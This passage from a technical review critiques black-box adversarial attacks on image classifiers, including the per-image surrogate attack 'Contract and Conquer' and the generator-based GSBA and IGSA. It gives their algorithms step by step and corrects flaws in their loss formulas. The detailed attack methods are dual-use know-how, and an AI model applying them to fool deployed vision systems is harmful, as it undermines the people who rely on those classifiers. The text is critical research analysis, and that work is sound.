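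Direct measurements support the same conclusion. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) trained 16 surrogates with 50,000 queries each, using Jacobian methods and Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 targets. The surrogates' accuracy ranged from 8% to 80%, and their fidelity on the same test images was 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points higher in every case. Moraffah and colleagues themselves later attribute the success of DFTA, ST-Data and DaST to the "high agreement" between those methods' surrogates and the target.

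The low figure might come from other inputs. Moraffah and colleagues define agreement as a share of "samples" without specifying which. Here are some possibilities:

- They may have used untargeted adversarial examples made on the surrogate. The surrogate gives each of these a wrong label, so the target agrees only if it makes the same mistake.
- They may have used generated images close to the boundary, where small errors in its position change the label.
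- They may have counted only images that the target misclassifies. Oliynyk and colleagues' best surrogate reproduced few of its target's mistakes.
- The calculation may contain an error. Comparing the two models' answers in different image orders, for example, would give about 10% agreement on CIFAR-10.

Targeted adversarial examples are a less likely explanation. When the attacker could see the ResNet-20's output probabilities, the three older methods' targeted attacks made it predict the chosen class in 39–41% of cases. If the surrogates also assigned these examples to the chosen class, they would agree with the ResNet-20 at least that often.

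If the figure refers to inputs near the boundary, it may be right, and it would support the view that surrogates misplace the boundary. But it would not show that low fidelity causes attacks to fail, since Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded using surrogates that were often wrong.

### Refitting the surrogate around one image

To alter a single photograph, an attacker needs the boundary to be right only near that photograph. *Contract And Conquer*, published in March 2026, builds an attack on this idea. It trains a separate surrogate for each image x and corrects it after every failed attempt:

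1. The attacker takes 10,000 random images from a held-out dataset, picks the 299 closest to x, and queries the target with them.
2. The attacker trains a ResNet-18 on these images and x.
3. The attacker looks for an adversarial example z on this surrogate, using three steps of a momentum attack within an l-infinity distance δ = 0.125 of x (about 32 grey levels).
4. The attacker queries the target with z. If the target misclassifies it, the attack has succeeded.
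5. Otherwise, the attacker adds z and the target's label for it to the training data, shrinks the search region, and returns to step 2.

A failed example is useful because it marks a place where the surrogate put the boundary too close to x. After round j, the search continues only within a distance

ρⱼ = t·‖zⱼ − zⱼ₋₁‖∞

of the latest example, where t = 0.99 and z₀ = x. The part of this region outside the original budget remains off limits. Each radius is at most t times the previous one, so successive examples have to move closer and closer together.

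The paper proves that the attack succeeds after a limited number of rounds, under three assumptions. Every new surrogate must give each of its training images the same label as the target model does, with a probability more than 2ε above that of the next most likely class. The surrogates' gradients must never exceed a bound γ. In every round, the attacker must find an adversarial example for the surrogate inside the shrinking region.

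Suppose the attack keeps failing. The latest two examples eventually lie less than ε/γ apart, too close for the surrogate's label to change between them. The surrogate gives the new example a wrong label, so it must give the previous one the same wrong label. But the previous example is in the training data, where the surrogate matches the target, so the target must have misclassified it already. The attack would then have stopped in the previous round. It follows that the attack needs at most about

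1 + ln(γδ/ε) / ln(1/t)

rounds. With illustrative values of γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 250.

This does not guarantee that every target can be fooled. If a target labels every image within δ of x correctly, no adversarial example exists, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker can always fool the surrogate. Each failed attack on the target adds another correctly labelled image near the search region, and the refitted surrogate may soon label everything in that region correctly. The paper notes that the assumptions can be checked in practice, but an attacker can check this assumption only for the current round, not in advance.

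The experiments used 100 correctly classified images per target. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under label access, with a nominal budget of 300 queries per image. The other attacks do not train a surrogate.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Mean l2 | Mean l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and Conquer | 100% | 291 | 2.68 | 0.061 |
| HopSkipJump (l2) | 100% | 300 | 2.70 | 0.174 |
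| HopSkipJump (l-infinity) | 100% | 311 | 3.28 | 0.082 |
| GeoDA | 96% | 301 | 3.39 | 0.071 |
| Sign-OPT | 92% | 289 | 3.64 | 0.242 |

The surrogate gave the smallest changes by both measures, though HopSkipJump's mean l2 distance was almost the same. The mean l-infinity distance of 0.061 is about 16/255, twice the common budget of 8/255, so the 100% success rate is not comparable with rates measured at that budget.

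After finding an adversarial example, the attack uses its remaining queries to look for a closer one, so the average of 291 queries mostly reflects the budget, not the number needed for a first success. The average is also lower than the 299 queries that step 1 alone should take, so this experiment used fewer starting images or counted queries differently. The ImageNet results are inconsistent too, because the mean l-infinity distance in three of the four experiments was between 0.144 and 0.165, although the listed δ allows no more than 0.125.

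The results also do not test the guarantee. On ImageNet, the attack has 500 queries per image and uses 300 of them on the starting images. In practice it makes ten adversarial examples per round, so the remaining 200 queries allow about 20 rounds. Shrinking the search region by a factor of 0.99 per round reduces it by less than a fifth over 20 rounds. The attack probably succeeds by fitting the surrogate near x and trying many candidates.

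Moraffah and Liu allow 1 million queries for training. At 291 queries per image, that would cover about 3,400 images, but the attacker would have to train a new network in every round for each image.

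## Training a generator to produce images near the boundary

A discriminative surrogate assigns probabilities to every possible image, but the attacker only needs images just across the target's decision boundary from the ones under attack. GSBA trains a generator to produce images near that boundary. Given a random vector z and a class y, the generator should return a realistic image G(z, y) that the target only barely assigns to y. To attack a photograph of a dog, the attacker searches for an almost identical image among those generated for other classes.

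In principle, a search limited to images near the boundary can still find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Suppose x′ is an adversarial example within distance δ of x. The target's probabilities change continuously along the straight line from x to x′, and the labels at the two ends differ, so the line must cross the boundary. The first crossing is no further from x than x′ is, and an image just beyond it is also an adversarial example.

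In the IGSA manuscript, Moraffah and colleagues also give an empirical reason for generating images near the boundary. They measured how far clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lie from the boundary, and found that many adversarial images and some clean ones were very close to it. The distance for adversarial images depends on the attack, since DeepFool stops just past the boundary while BIM keeps raising the loss. Moraffah and colleagues add that learning the distribution of all adversarial examples would take exponentially many examples, whereas an attacker only needs to find some.

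### A forerunner that models the whole distribution

Moraffah, Sheth and Liu (2022), in *Exploring the Target Distribution for Surrogate-Based Black-Box Attacks*, had already proposed a generative surrogate, which later papers call TDB. They objected that discriminative surrogates only copy the target's outputs on a given set of inputs, and that attacks on them rely on noisy gradients in thousands of dimensions. TDB instead learns the joint distribution p(x, y) of the target's inputs and outputs.

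TDB builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of latent numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. TDB separates class-dependent factors, which affect the target's output, from class-irrelevant ones. In a photograph of a dog, the shape of the ears might be class-dependent and the background class-irrelevant. The attack changes the class-dependent factors directly instead of following a gradient through the pixels. Such a change could easily be visible, so the attacker still has to find a small one.

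Moraffah and Liu call TDB query-intensive, and write that learning the distribution for every pair of input and output takes an exponential number of queries. They do not derive this. It would hold for a method that learned about each kind of image separately: even if every pixel value could only be dark or bright, there would be 2³⁰⁷² different 32×32 colour images. But neural networks generalise from one image to similar ones. The joint distribution also factors as

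p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

and only the second factor depends on the target. A classifier does not define a distribution over images, so the attacker has to get p(x) from a collection of images, which takes no queries. In the GSBA experiments, TDB had the same budget of 1 million queries as the other methods and came second to GSBA, so it clearly works without an exponential number.

Restricting the generator to the boundary does not shrink the problem much, because the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. GSBA could still save queries by concentrating them where the target's answer is uncertain. A model of the whole distribution also needs some queries deep inside each class, where the answer is easy to predict.

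### Generative and discriminative classifiers with few samples

A classical result is that generative models can learn from fewer examples than discriminative ones. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Both classify with a linear rule, but they learn it differently. Naive Bayes, the generative model, estimates how often each feature occurs in each class, treats the features as independent within a class, and uses Bayes' rule to get p(y | x). Logistic regression fits p(y | x) directly.

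With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear rule. But to get close to its final error, it needs a number of examples proportional to n, the number of features. Naive Bayes can get close to its own final error, which is usually higher, with a number proportional to log n. Naive Bayes may therefore be more accurate with few examples, and logistic regression overtakes it as the number of examples grows.

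The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the probability that one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). For two classes and n yes-or-no features there are 2n estimates, so the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most

4n · exp(−2ε²m).

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, about 621 examples per class keep this below 5%. With ten times as many features, only 115 more examples per class are needed. Small errors in the n estimates can still add up, so Ng and Jordan also need conditions under which the evidence for the correct class grows in proportion to n, such as a fixed share of the features differing between the classes and the features not being too strongly dependent. Their experiments on 15 small datasets mostly followed the predicted pattern.

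The advantage depends heavily on treating features as independent. Ng and Jordan point out that it disappears if the generative model also has to estimate how every pair of features varies together, as in an earlier comparison by Bradley Efron. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the model would have to estimate about 4.7 million variances and covariances, and the estimated covariance matrix cannot be inverted when there are fewer examples than features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a realistic model of images can't ignore these dependencies.

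In later tests, the advantage appeared only in some settings. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to more than two classes and trained both linear classifiers on features from seven pretrained image networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 comparisons, but was more accurate at small sample sizes in only about half of them. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers from scratch to classify text. With few examples, generative models outperformed a discriminative one at 6 and 12 layers. With one layer, every model was close to chance on small datasets, and only the discriminative one improved as the data grew.

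Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, restate the argument for neural networks. For a model trained on n examples, where n now counts examples, the expected error is approximately

b + v/(2n),

where b is the error that remains with unlimited data and v measures how much the model depends on its particular sample. The discriminative model never has the higher b. If the joint model can represent the data exactly, the generative model does not have the higher v. With illustrative values of b = 5 and v = 20 for the generative model and b = 1 and v = 100 for the discriminative one, the generative model is better below ten examples and worse above. Thiry and Guth explain that its lower v comes from the images themselves. One set of parameters describes both p(x) and p(y | x), so learning what images look like also helps to classify them.

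Moraffah and Liu do not cite this result, and it does not apply to GSBA. GSBA's generator is not a classifier, and the attacker cannot use Bayes' rule to turn it into one because a GAN gives no explicit probability for an image. The generator also shares no parameters with the auxiliary classifier, the discriminative copy trained on the target's outputs. Learning to generate realistic images therefore does not directly improve the copy's estimate of p(y | x), whereas it would in a joint model. TDB does model a joint distribution, so the advantage is more likely to apply there, though a VAE for images is very different from naive Bayes.

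### Making realistic images of a chosen class

GSBA trains its generator to minimise a sum of five terms:

L = L_G + L_G^adv + α₁·L_cnt + α₂·L_sim + α₃·L_div.

The first two terms reward realism, the third the right class, the fourth closeness to the boundary and the fifth variety. Moraffah and Liu set all the weights to 1. (They print α₂ twice in the formula, which makes no difference with equal weights.)

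The first term is the usual GAN loss for a generator,

L_G = E[log(1 − D(G(z, y)))],

where D is the discriminator. The three terms after the realism terms depend only on a classifier's output, and a generator could satisfy those with patterns that look like static. Images of that kind may be good enough for training a surrogate, but GSBA needs outputs that nearly match real photographs.

The attacker therefore needs a collection of real images. Moraffah and colleagues train IGSA's generator, which has almost the same loss, on the target's own training set. When they replaced CIFAR-10 images with images from CINIC-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 81% and 85%. They conclude that the exact source matters little as long as the images come from the same classes. This requirement is still stricter than that of Knockoff Nets, which can use photographs unrelated to the target's task.

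The second term, L_G^adv, is the same loss with adversarial images in place of the clean ones. A discriminator trained only on clean images may learn to reject the faint patterns that adversarial changes leave, and so push the generator away from the images the attacker wants. To avoid this, the attacker also trains the discriminator to accept real images altered with BIM. The generator's own loss contains no real images, clean or altered, so if one discriminator handles both sets, L_G and L_G^adv are identical for the generator, and the adversarial images affect it only by changing what the discriminator accepts.

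BIM needs gradients, so the attacker runs it on the auxiliary classifier, with output probabilities S(x). The auxiliary classifier misclassifies the resulting images, but the target may not. IGSA instead uses DeepFool, which seems better suited to a generator of boundary images.

The third term controls the class. It is the cross-entropy

L_cnt = −log S_y(G(z, y)),

which is small when the auxiliary classifier assigns the image to the requested class y. Without this term, the generator could ignore y, since the discriminator accepts any realistic image. An attacker who asked for a cat resembling a certain dog might then simply get the dog. Moraffah and Liu print this formula with the target T in place of S, but they explain a few lines later that the attacker cannot train through the target and has to use the copy. The IGSA manuscript prints it with S.

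### Moving the images to the boundary

The inter-class similarity term should bring each image to a tie between its own class and the next most probable one. Its printed form is

L_sim = maxⱼ≠ᵧ log S_j(x) − log S_y(x).

For an image that the auxiliary classifier assigns to y, the printed term is the margin with its sign reversed. If the class probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, with y first, the term is ln 0.07 − ln 0.90 = −2.55. It is −0.69 for probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and 0 when y ties with the next most likely class. Minimising the term therefore moves the image away from the boundary and deeper into class y.

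Moraffah and Liu write that minimising the term lowers the probability of the original class, but it actually raises it. The mistake probably comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, on which the term is based. That attack minimises a similar expression to move an image into a chosen wrong class t. When t is replaced with the image's own class y, the same minimisation makes the classifier more certain of y.

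Reversing the sign is not enough to fix it. The class-control term is −log S_y, so with equal weights the two terms add up to −log S_j, where j is the most probable other class. This sum is lowest when the wrong class has all the probability, so the generator would carry the image across the boundary and far beyond it. What works is the absolute value:

L_sim = |log S_y(x) − maxⱼ≠ᵧ log S_j(x)|.

The table adds each version of the similarity term to the class-control term. Training favours the lowest sum in each column.

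| Probabilities, class y first | Similarity term as printed | Class control | Sum, as printed | Sum, sign reversed | Sum, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −2.55 | 0.11 | −2.45 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.51 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 0.51 | 1.90 |

The tie is the best of the four only when the absolute value is used. With it, the sum is lowest, over all possible probabilities, when class y and one other class each have a probability of 0.5.

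Sun and colleagues introduced this loss for training surrogates in ST-Data. They take the absolute value after averaging over the batch, so an image well inside its class can cancel out one equally far on the wrong side, even though neither is near the boundary. The class-control term discourages this because such a pair has a higher average cross-entropy. With two classes, images with margins of 2 and −2 average 1.13, compared with 0.69 for two images on the boundary.

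The IGSA manuscript repeats the printed formula without the absolute value. Adding the term raised the success rate considerably in both papers' experiments, so the code presumably uses a version that works.

Even the corrected term trains the generator toward an exact tie, where the label is undecided. An attacker who wants a cat-labelled image close to a dog photograph needs the image slightly on the cat side. A small positive margin would be a better goal, particularly since the copy's boundary does not exactly match the target's.

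### Covering every part of the boundary

As in ST-Data, the terms so far allow the generator to place every cat image near the boundary with dogs. This matters most for targeted attacks, since an attacker who wants a photograph of a ship labelled as a cat needs cat images near the boundary with ships. Moraffah and colleagues add that GANs are already prone to mode collapse, in which many latent inputs produce nearly the same image.

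The intra-class diversity term looks at a group of images generated for class y. The attacker averages the auxiliary classifier's probabilities for each of the other classes over the group, and rescales the averages p̄ⱼ so that they add up to 1. Their entropy is

H = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ ln p̄ⱼ.

If the images lie near ties and their runner-up classes are spread evenly over the nine other classes of CIFAR-10, each average is about 1/9 and the entropy is ln 9, or about 2.20. If every image has the same runner-up and the remaining classes get almost no probability, the entropy is close to 0. The attacker wants high entropy and the generator minimises its loss, so the intended term is L_div = −H.

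The formulas in both papers contain two errors. First, they leave out the logarithm, defining the entropy as −(1/K)·Σⱼ p̄ⱼ, where K is the number of classes in the sum. When the averages add up to 1, this equals −1/K (−1/9 for nine classes) however the classes are spread, so the generator can't learn from it. Second, they add the entropy to the loss without a minus sign. Even with the logarithm restored, training would then lower the entropy and push all the images of a class towards the same runner-up, which the term is meant to prevent. Sun and colleagues avoid the sign problem by minimising a standard deviation instead.

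The diversity term also depends on the other terms. An image with a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes is at a tie and contributes to maximum entropy, but it doesn't look like anything in particular. Class control penalizes such an image by −ln 0.1 = 2.30, compared with −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for an image split evenly between two classes, and the discriminator should reject it as well.

Covering the neighbouring classes evenly is harder when there are more classes. For CIFAR-100, IGSA trains on batches of 1,000 images, or about ten per class if the classes appear equally often. If each of those ten images has a single runner-up class, they cover at most ten of the 99 neighbouring classes, and the entropy cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30, compared with a maximum of ln 99 = 4.60. Different batches can cover different neighbours, but the loss scores each batch separately and does not reward this.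 Some pairs of classes, such as tractor and trout, may also have no natural-looking images between them, and for those pairs the goals of realism and diversity conflict.

### The auxiliary classifier

To train the generator, the attacker computes the gradient of each term with respect to the generated image and backpropagates it through the generator, as in MAZE. The target returns only labels or probabilities, so the attacker uses the auxiliary classifier S to compute the gradients of terms that depend on a classifier.

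The attacker trains S on generated images and the target's outputs for them. The loss is cross-entropy under label access and squared distance under probability access. In IGSA, S is a VGG-13 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and both are trained from random weights.

All the generator's information about the target therefore comes through S. The discriminator compares generated images with real and BIM-altered ones, and the BIM-altered images come from S. Class control, similarity and diversity are all functions of S's output. If training goes perfectly, the generator produces images on the boundary of S, which miss the target's boundary wherever the two boundaries differ.

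In the toy model of the previous section, a surrogate trained on 10,000 labels had a boundary at an angle of about 35° to the target's. An image on the surrogate's boundary, at a distance of 2 from the nearest point where the two boundaries cross, lies 2·sin 35° = 1.15 from the target's boundary. This is about two-thirds of the largest l2 distance that an 8/255 budget allows. The target gives the image the class the attacker wants on one side of the crossing and the wrong class on the other. S gives the two classes equal scores on both sides, so the generator gets no information from S about which side an image is on.

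The generator in GSBA learns where to put its images from a discriminative surrogate trained on limited samples. Moraffah and Liu introduce the method with a diagram that leaves out this dependence. It shows a discriminative surrogate whose misplaced boundary misses an adversarial example, next to a generative surrogate that samples the example directly. They write that the attack on the generative surrogate does not rely on the decision boundaries. This is true of the final search, which uses only the generator, but not of the generator's training.

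The attacker can correct these errors during training. As the generator moves its images towards the boundary of S, the attacker queries the target with them and updates S where its boundary is misplaced. The generator then moves its images towards the new boundary. S may end up more accurate near the boundary than a surrogate trained on ordinary photographs, but an attacker could also benefit from the correction by running PGD on S.

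If the target returns probabilities, the attacker could estimate the target's gradient from extra queries instead of using S, as MAZE does. But using ten random directions takes 11 queries per generated image, so a budget of 1 million queries would cover only about 91,000 images.

A generator could still improve on a direct attack on S by avoiding some of that attack's errors. PGD can change an image in any direction that raises the loss of S, including directions in which natural images never vary. In those directions, the gradient of S may be a poor guide to the target's gradient. A generator trained to produce realistic images mostly avoids them. If GSBA transfers better than PGD on the same auxiliary classifier, this is a more likely reason than a more accurate approximation of the target's boundary.

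## Searching the generator for an adversarial example

Once the attacker has trained the generator, the search for a near-identical image of another class involves neither the target nor the auxiliary classifier.

### The search, step by step

For a photograph x and a perturbation budget δ, the untargeted attack of Moraffah and Liu works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a wrong class y and a starting latent input z.
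2. The attacker adjusts z to reduce the distance ‖G(z, y) − x‖ until it stops falling, and stores the resulting image.
3. The attacker repeats this for every other wrong class.
4. The attacker keeps whichever stored image is nearest to x.
5. If its distance from x is at most δ, the attack returns it. Otherwise the attack fails.

A targeted attack runs the search only for the class the attacker wants, then applies the same distance test.

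The usual method for step 2 is gradient descent. For the squared distance, the gradient with respect to z is

2·Jᵀ(G(z, y) − x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to z. Computing it takes one pass forward through the generator and one pass back. The descent stops once the remaining difference between the two images is perpendicular to every change that a small adjustment of z can make. That can happen a long way from the best z.

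Suppose the photograph shows a dog, δ is 1.0, and there are three wrong classes:

| Class | Nearest generated image | Within δ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.8 | no |
| Fox | 0.9 | yes |
| Horse | 2.4 | no |

The untargeted attack returns the fox image, which passes the distance test. A targeted attack that has to produce "horse" fails the test because the only relevant distance, 2.4, is too large.

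Moraffah and Liu describe the search as covering every class except the original, but their printed algorithm loops over all classes. An untargeted attack has to leave the original class out. Otherwise, if the nearest generated dog were at a distance of 0.6, the algorithm would return it instead of the fox, and the attack would fail because the target would most likely correctly label it "dog".

The algorithm also never checks how the target labels the image it returns. Moraffah and Liu argue that the closest generated image from another class is very likely to be adversarial, but this is least certain for the images the search favours. The generator is trained so that, on average over random latent inputs, the auxiliary classifier labels its fox images as foxes. The search then picks the fox image that most resembles a particular dog, and nothing in its loss keeps that image on the fox side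 of the boundary. The attacker can at least run the auxiliary classifier on the result without querying the target. Anyone measuring the attack success rate has to check the target's label as well, or the rate will include images that the target still classifies correctly.

### The cost of a "single step"

Moraffah and Liu report that GSBA takes one step per image, while PGD on the auxiliary classifier takes more than 250. They use the number of steps to measure running time, but the two kinds of step are not comparable, because GSBA's single step contains a complete latent search for every wrong class. One entry in their ablation results also gives 17 steps for a partial version of GSBA, which they do not explain.

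The paper's main text does not give the number of gradient steps per search, so the table estimates it for GSBA from a similar search in *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018). This defence replaces each incoming image with the nearest output of a GAN before classifying it, and its search used 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. The table also assumes that a gradient through the generator takes as much computation as one through the auxiliary classifier.

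| Attack | Searches per image | Gradient steps, one start | Gradient steps, ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Untargeted, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 19,800 | 198,000 |

Under these assumptions, the untargeted attack on CIFAR-100 takes about 79 times as much computation as 250 PGD steps if each search has one start, and about 790 times as much if each has ten. Even with one start and only three gradient steps per search, it would take 297 steps in total. Only the targeted attack with a single start takes less computation than PGD.

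An attacker can run the searches for different classes and starting points in parallel, so the wait may be much shorter than these totals suggest. Using a graphics card of the time and small greyscale images, Samangouei and colleagues ran 200 steps in 0.54 seconds from one starting point and in 0.68 seconds from ten. Running 99 of the ten-start searches one after another would take 67 seconds.

Restarts are hard to avoid. According to *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey of methods for finding the latent input behind an image, the result depends strongly on the starting point, and a stable reconstruction may require a prohibitive number of random starts. In one of the experiments by Samangouei and colleagues, a classifier trained on MNIST digits recognised only 64% of unaltered test digits after reconstruction from a single start, but 96% with ten starts and 98% with twenty. In GSBA, a search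 that gets stuck returns an image further from the photograph than necessary, so the attack may fail the distance test.

The extra computing matters less for security than it might seem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Neither GSBA nor PGD on the auxiliary classifier queries the target at this stage. Comparing their step counts reveals little about running time or danger, so GSBA should be judged by its success rates.

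### How close a GAN can come to a photograph

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the mean squared error to (8/255)², or about 0.001 per value. The l-infinity test is much stricter than this limit on the mean, because an image fails if a single value is off by more than 8 grey levels. A reconstruction can look excellent and still fail if one sharp edge is a pixel out of place.

Measured errors are larger than this. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) estimated how far real test images lie from a generator's nearest output, and found an average squared error per pixel of 0.005 for MNIST and 0.020 for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. In a 32×32 colour image, errors of that size would amount to l2 distances of 3.9 and 7.8, well above the budget's maximum of 1.74. Some generators use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which makes squared errors four times as large.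 If these generators did, the errors on the usual scale would be 0.00125 and 0.005, still above 0.001.

A large error could mean that the search failed or that the generator cannot produce the image. Researchers can distinguish the two by searching for images that the generator made, which it can reproduce exactly. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) compared 1,000 generated images with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The search recovered the generated images well but left a high error for the photographs, and the paper concludes that the generator's latent space cannot represent them. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) used a more thorough search, which also typically recovered generated images. The search started from the closest of about 500 generated images and ran for 500 to 750 steps, and the whole process was repeated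 about four times.

Training the generator on the photograph itself would probably not help much. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) measured reconstruction errors for two GANs trained on 26,000 photographs of faces, and the errors for training images and unseen images barely differed. GANs of this kind evidently do not store their training images well enough to reproduce them accurately.

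A count of dimensions makes these results less surprising. Suppose z consists of 100 numbers, and the photograph contains fine texture or camera noise that varies independently by about 5 grey levels per value. Near any given output, adjusting 100 numbers can cancel the noise in at most 100 of the 3,072 directions. The remaining distance is about

√2,972 × 5/255 ≈ 1.07,

which already exceeds the δ of 1.0 in the example above, even if everything else in the image matches perfectly.

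An attacker could search over the output of the generator's first layer as well as the latent input. When *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity* did this, the error for photographs fell almost to the level for generated images. But GSBA trains the generator so that ordinary latent inputs produce images near the decision boundary and in the requested class, and images produced by altering an internal layer need not have either property.

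Also, all these measurements allow any output of the generator, whereas GSBA has the harder task of finding an image of a wrong class. The generator's nearest fox image can't be closer to the dog photograph than its nearest image of any class, so the general reconstruction error is a lower limit on the distance GSBA can reach.

Samangouei and colleagues, however, cite a proof that the expected distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero if the generator has enough capacity and its distribution converges to that of the data. For GSBA, the data would be the BIM-altered photographs, which are very close to real ones but which the auxiliary classifier mislabels. A generator that reproduced their distribution perfectly could therefore produce the kind of image GSBA looks for. The measured errors suggest that actual GANs are far from this ideal, but GSBA's images are small,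 and none of these measurements used a generator trained as GSBA's is.

Moraffah and Liu report that GSBA finds images within the budget for most photographs. They do not give their value of δ or their choice of distance in the main text, so it is hard to say whether this contradicts the other measurements.

### Adversarial examples among a generator's outputs

Defense-GAN makes the opposite assumption to GSBA. Samangouei and colleagues trained the GAN on unaltered images and assumed that adversarial examples would lie further from its outputs than clean images do. Replacing an image with the nearest output should then remove the adversarial change. However, when they used the GAN to reconstruct digits that FGSM had altered, the classifier's accuracy rose to 93.1% with 400 search steps and fell to 90.1% with 1,600. They attribute the drop to the longer search starting to reproduce some of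 the adversarial noise.

Athalye and colleagues then showed that a GAN trained on clean digits can produce adversarial examples close to given test digits. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier mislabels the image. The search started from the best reconstruction of x and ran for 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per digit. It always succeeded. The average l2 distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for adversarial examples that could change the pixels freely. Staying within the generator's outputs therefore made the necessary change 1.46 times as large.

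This is the best direct evidence for the idea behind GSBA's search, but the attacker in this experiment had two advantages. The second term of the loss used the classifier's own gradients, so the search could keep adjusting the image until the label changed. GSBA's search has no such term and relies on the generator's training to get the label right. The generator could also reconstruct a 7 as a 7 and then alter it slightly, while GSBA has to start from an image it generated as a different class. The images were also handwritten digits, which are much simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10. A distance of 2.1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 19 grey levels.

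These examples did not fool Defense-GAN itself. Given an image that its generator can produce exactly, a perfect search would return the same image. The actual search returned a slightly different one, which the classifier usually labelled correctly. So even when a latent search recovers a generated image well by ordinary standards, the small remaining error can change the label. A different attack by Athalye and colleagues, which approximated the gradient through the search, succeeded on 45% of digits.

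*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas et al., 2017) solved this problem by searching for generated images that stay misclassified under small random changes. At each step, the search averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. With an l2 limit of about 4.0, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. GSBA's search could use the same idea to move images off the exact tie that training aims for.

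Jalal and colleagues also searched for pairs of generated images that are nearly identical but get different labels, without requiring either image to match a real photograph. On CelebA, with a classifier that predicts gender, they aimed for an average squared difference of at most 0.0002 per value. The search met this condition for 93% of pairs, and 57% of those received different labels. So a generator can easily produce images on both sides of a decision boundary that are closer together than an 8/255 budget requires. GSBA also needs one of them to match a given photograph, and the reconstruction errors suggest that this is harder.

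### Using the generator to guide an attack on the surrogate

The IGSA attack of Moraffah and colleagues avoids the reconstruction problem. It keeps the discriminative surrogate and alters the photograph's pixels directly, so the result does not have to be an image that the generator can produce. The generator only influences the direction of the change. The attack minimises

L_att + λ·‖x′ − x*‖,

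where x′ is the altered photograph, x* is the generated image nearest to x′, and L_att is the loss of an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate, such as FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner. The weight λ is 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, and the distance is l2. In a targeted attack, x* must come from the class the attacker wants. In an untargeted one it can come from any class. The formula does not exclude the original class here either, so x* may pull the image back towards its correct label.

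Moraffah and colleagues want to reward images that are probable under the generator's distribution. A GAN does not provide this probability, so they use the distance to the nearest generated image instead. They expect the two parts of the loss to correct each other. x* indicates where adversarial examples tend to lie, even if the surrogate's boundary is wrong. The surrogate helps to pick out the generated images that are adversarial, since many are not.

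Combining the surrogate's gradient with the direction towards x* helps more when their errors are different. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.5 with the best direction for crossing the target's boundary. If their errors are unrelated, their equally weighted sum has a cosine of 1/√2.5, or 0.63. Crossing a boundary at a distance of 0.5 then takes a step of 0.79, compared with 1.0 for either direction alone. If the errors are identical, the sum is no better than either direction alone. IGSA's generator learned where the boundary is from the same surrogate, so some of the errors are probably shared. What it learned about realistic images came from the discriminator and is more likely to add new information.

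The extra term may also help in a simpler way. Moraffah and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner attack by default, and its small changes often transfer poorly because they stop just past the surrogate's boundary. Once the image has crossed it, the l2 version of the attack minimises only the squared distance to x. With IGSA's term added, the image settles where the two pulls balance. If x* is far enough away, and the attack moves straight from x towards it, the balance is at a distance s from x where

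2s = λ, so s = λ/2.

For the four values of λ, this gives distances of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A large λ pushes the image well past the surrogate's boundary, which should improve transfer even if x* is not a particularly good guide. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since Moraffah and colleagues report that the term also improves FGSM and PGD, which normally use most of the budget without it. A fair test would replace x* with a random real image of another class and keep the change the same size.

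When λ is very large, IGSA's search is close to GSBA's. The altered photograph moves straight towards the nearest generated image and stops either there or at the edge of the budget. In the earlier example, a targeted attack on "horse" would move the dog photograph a distance of 1.0 towards the horse image 2.4 away, whereas GSBA would end without a result. The target may not change its label within that distance.

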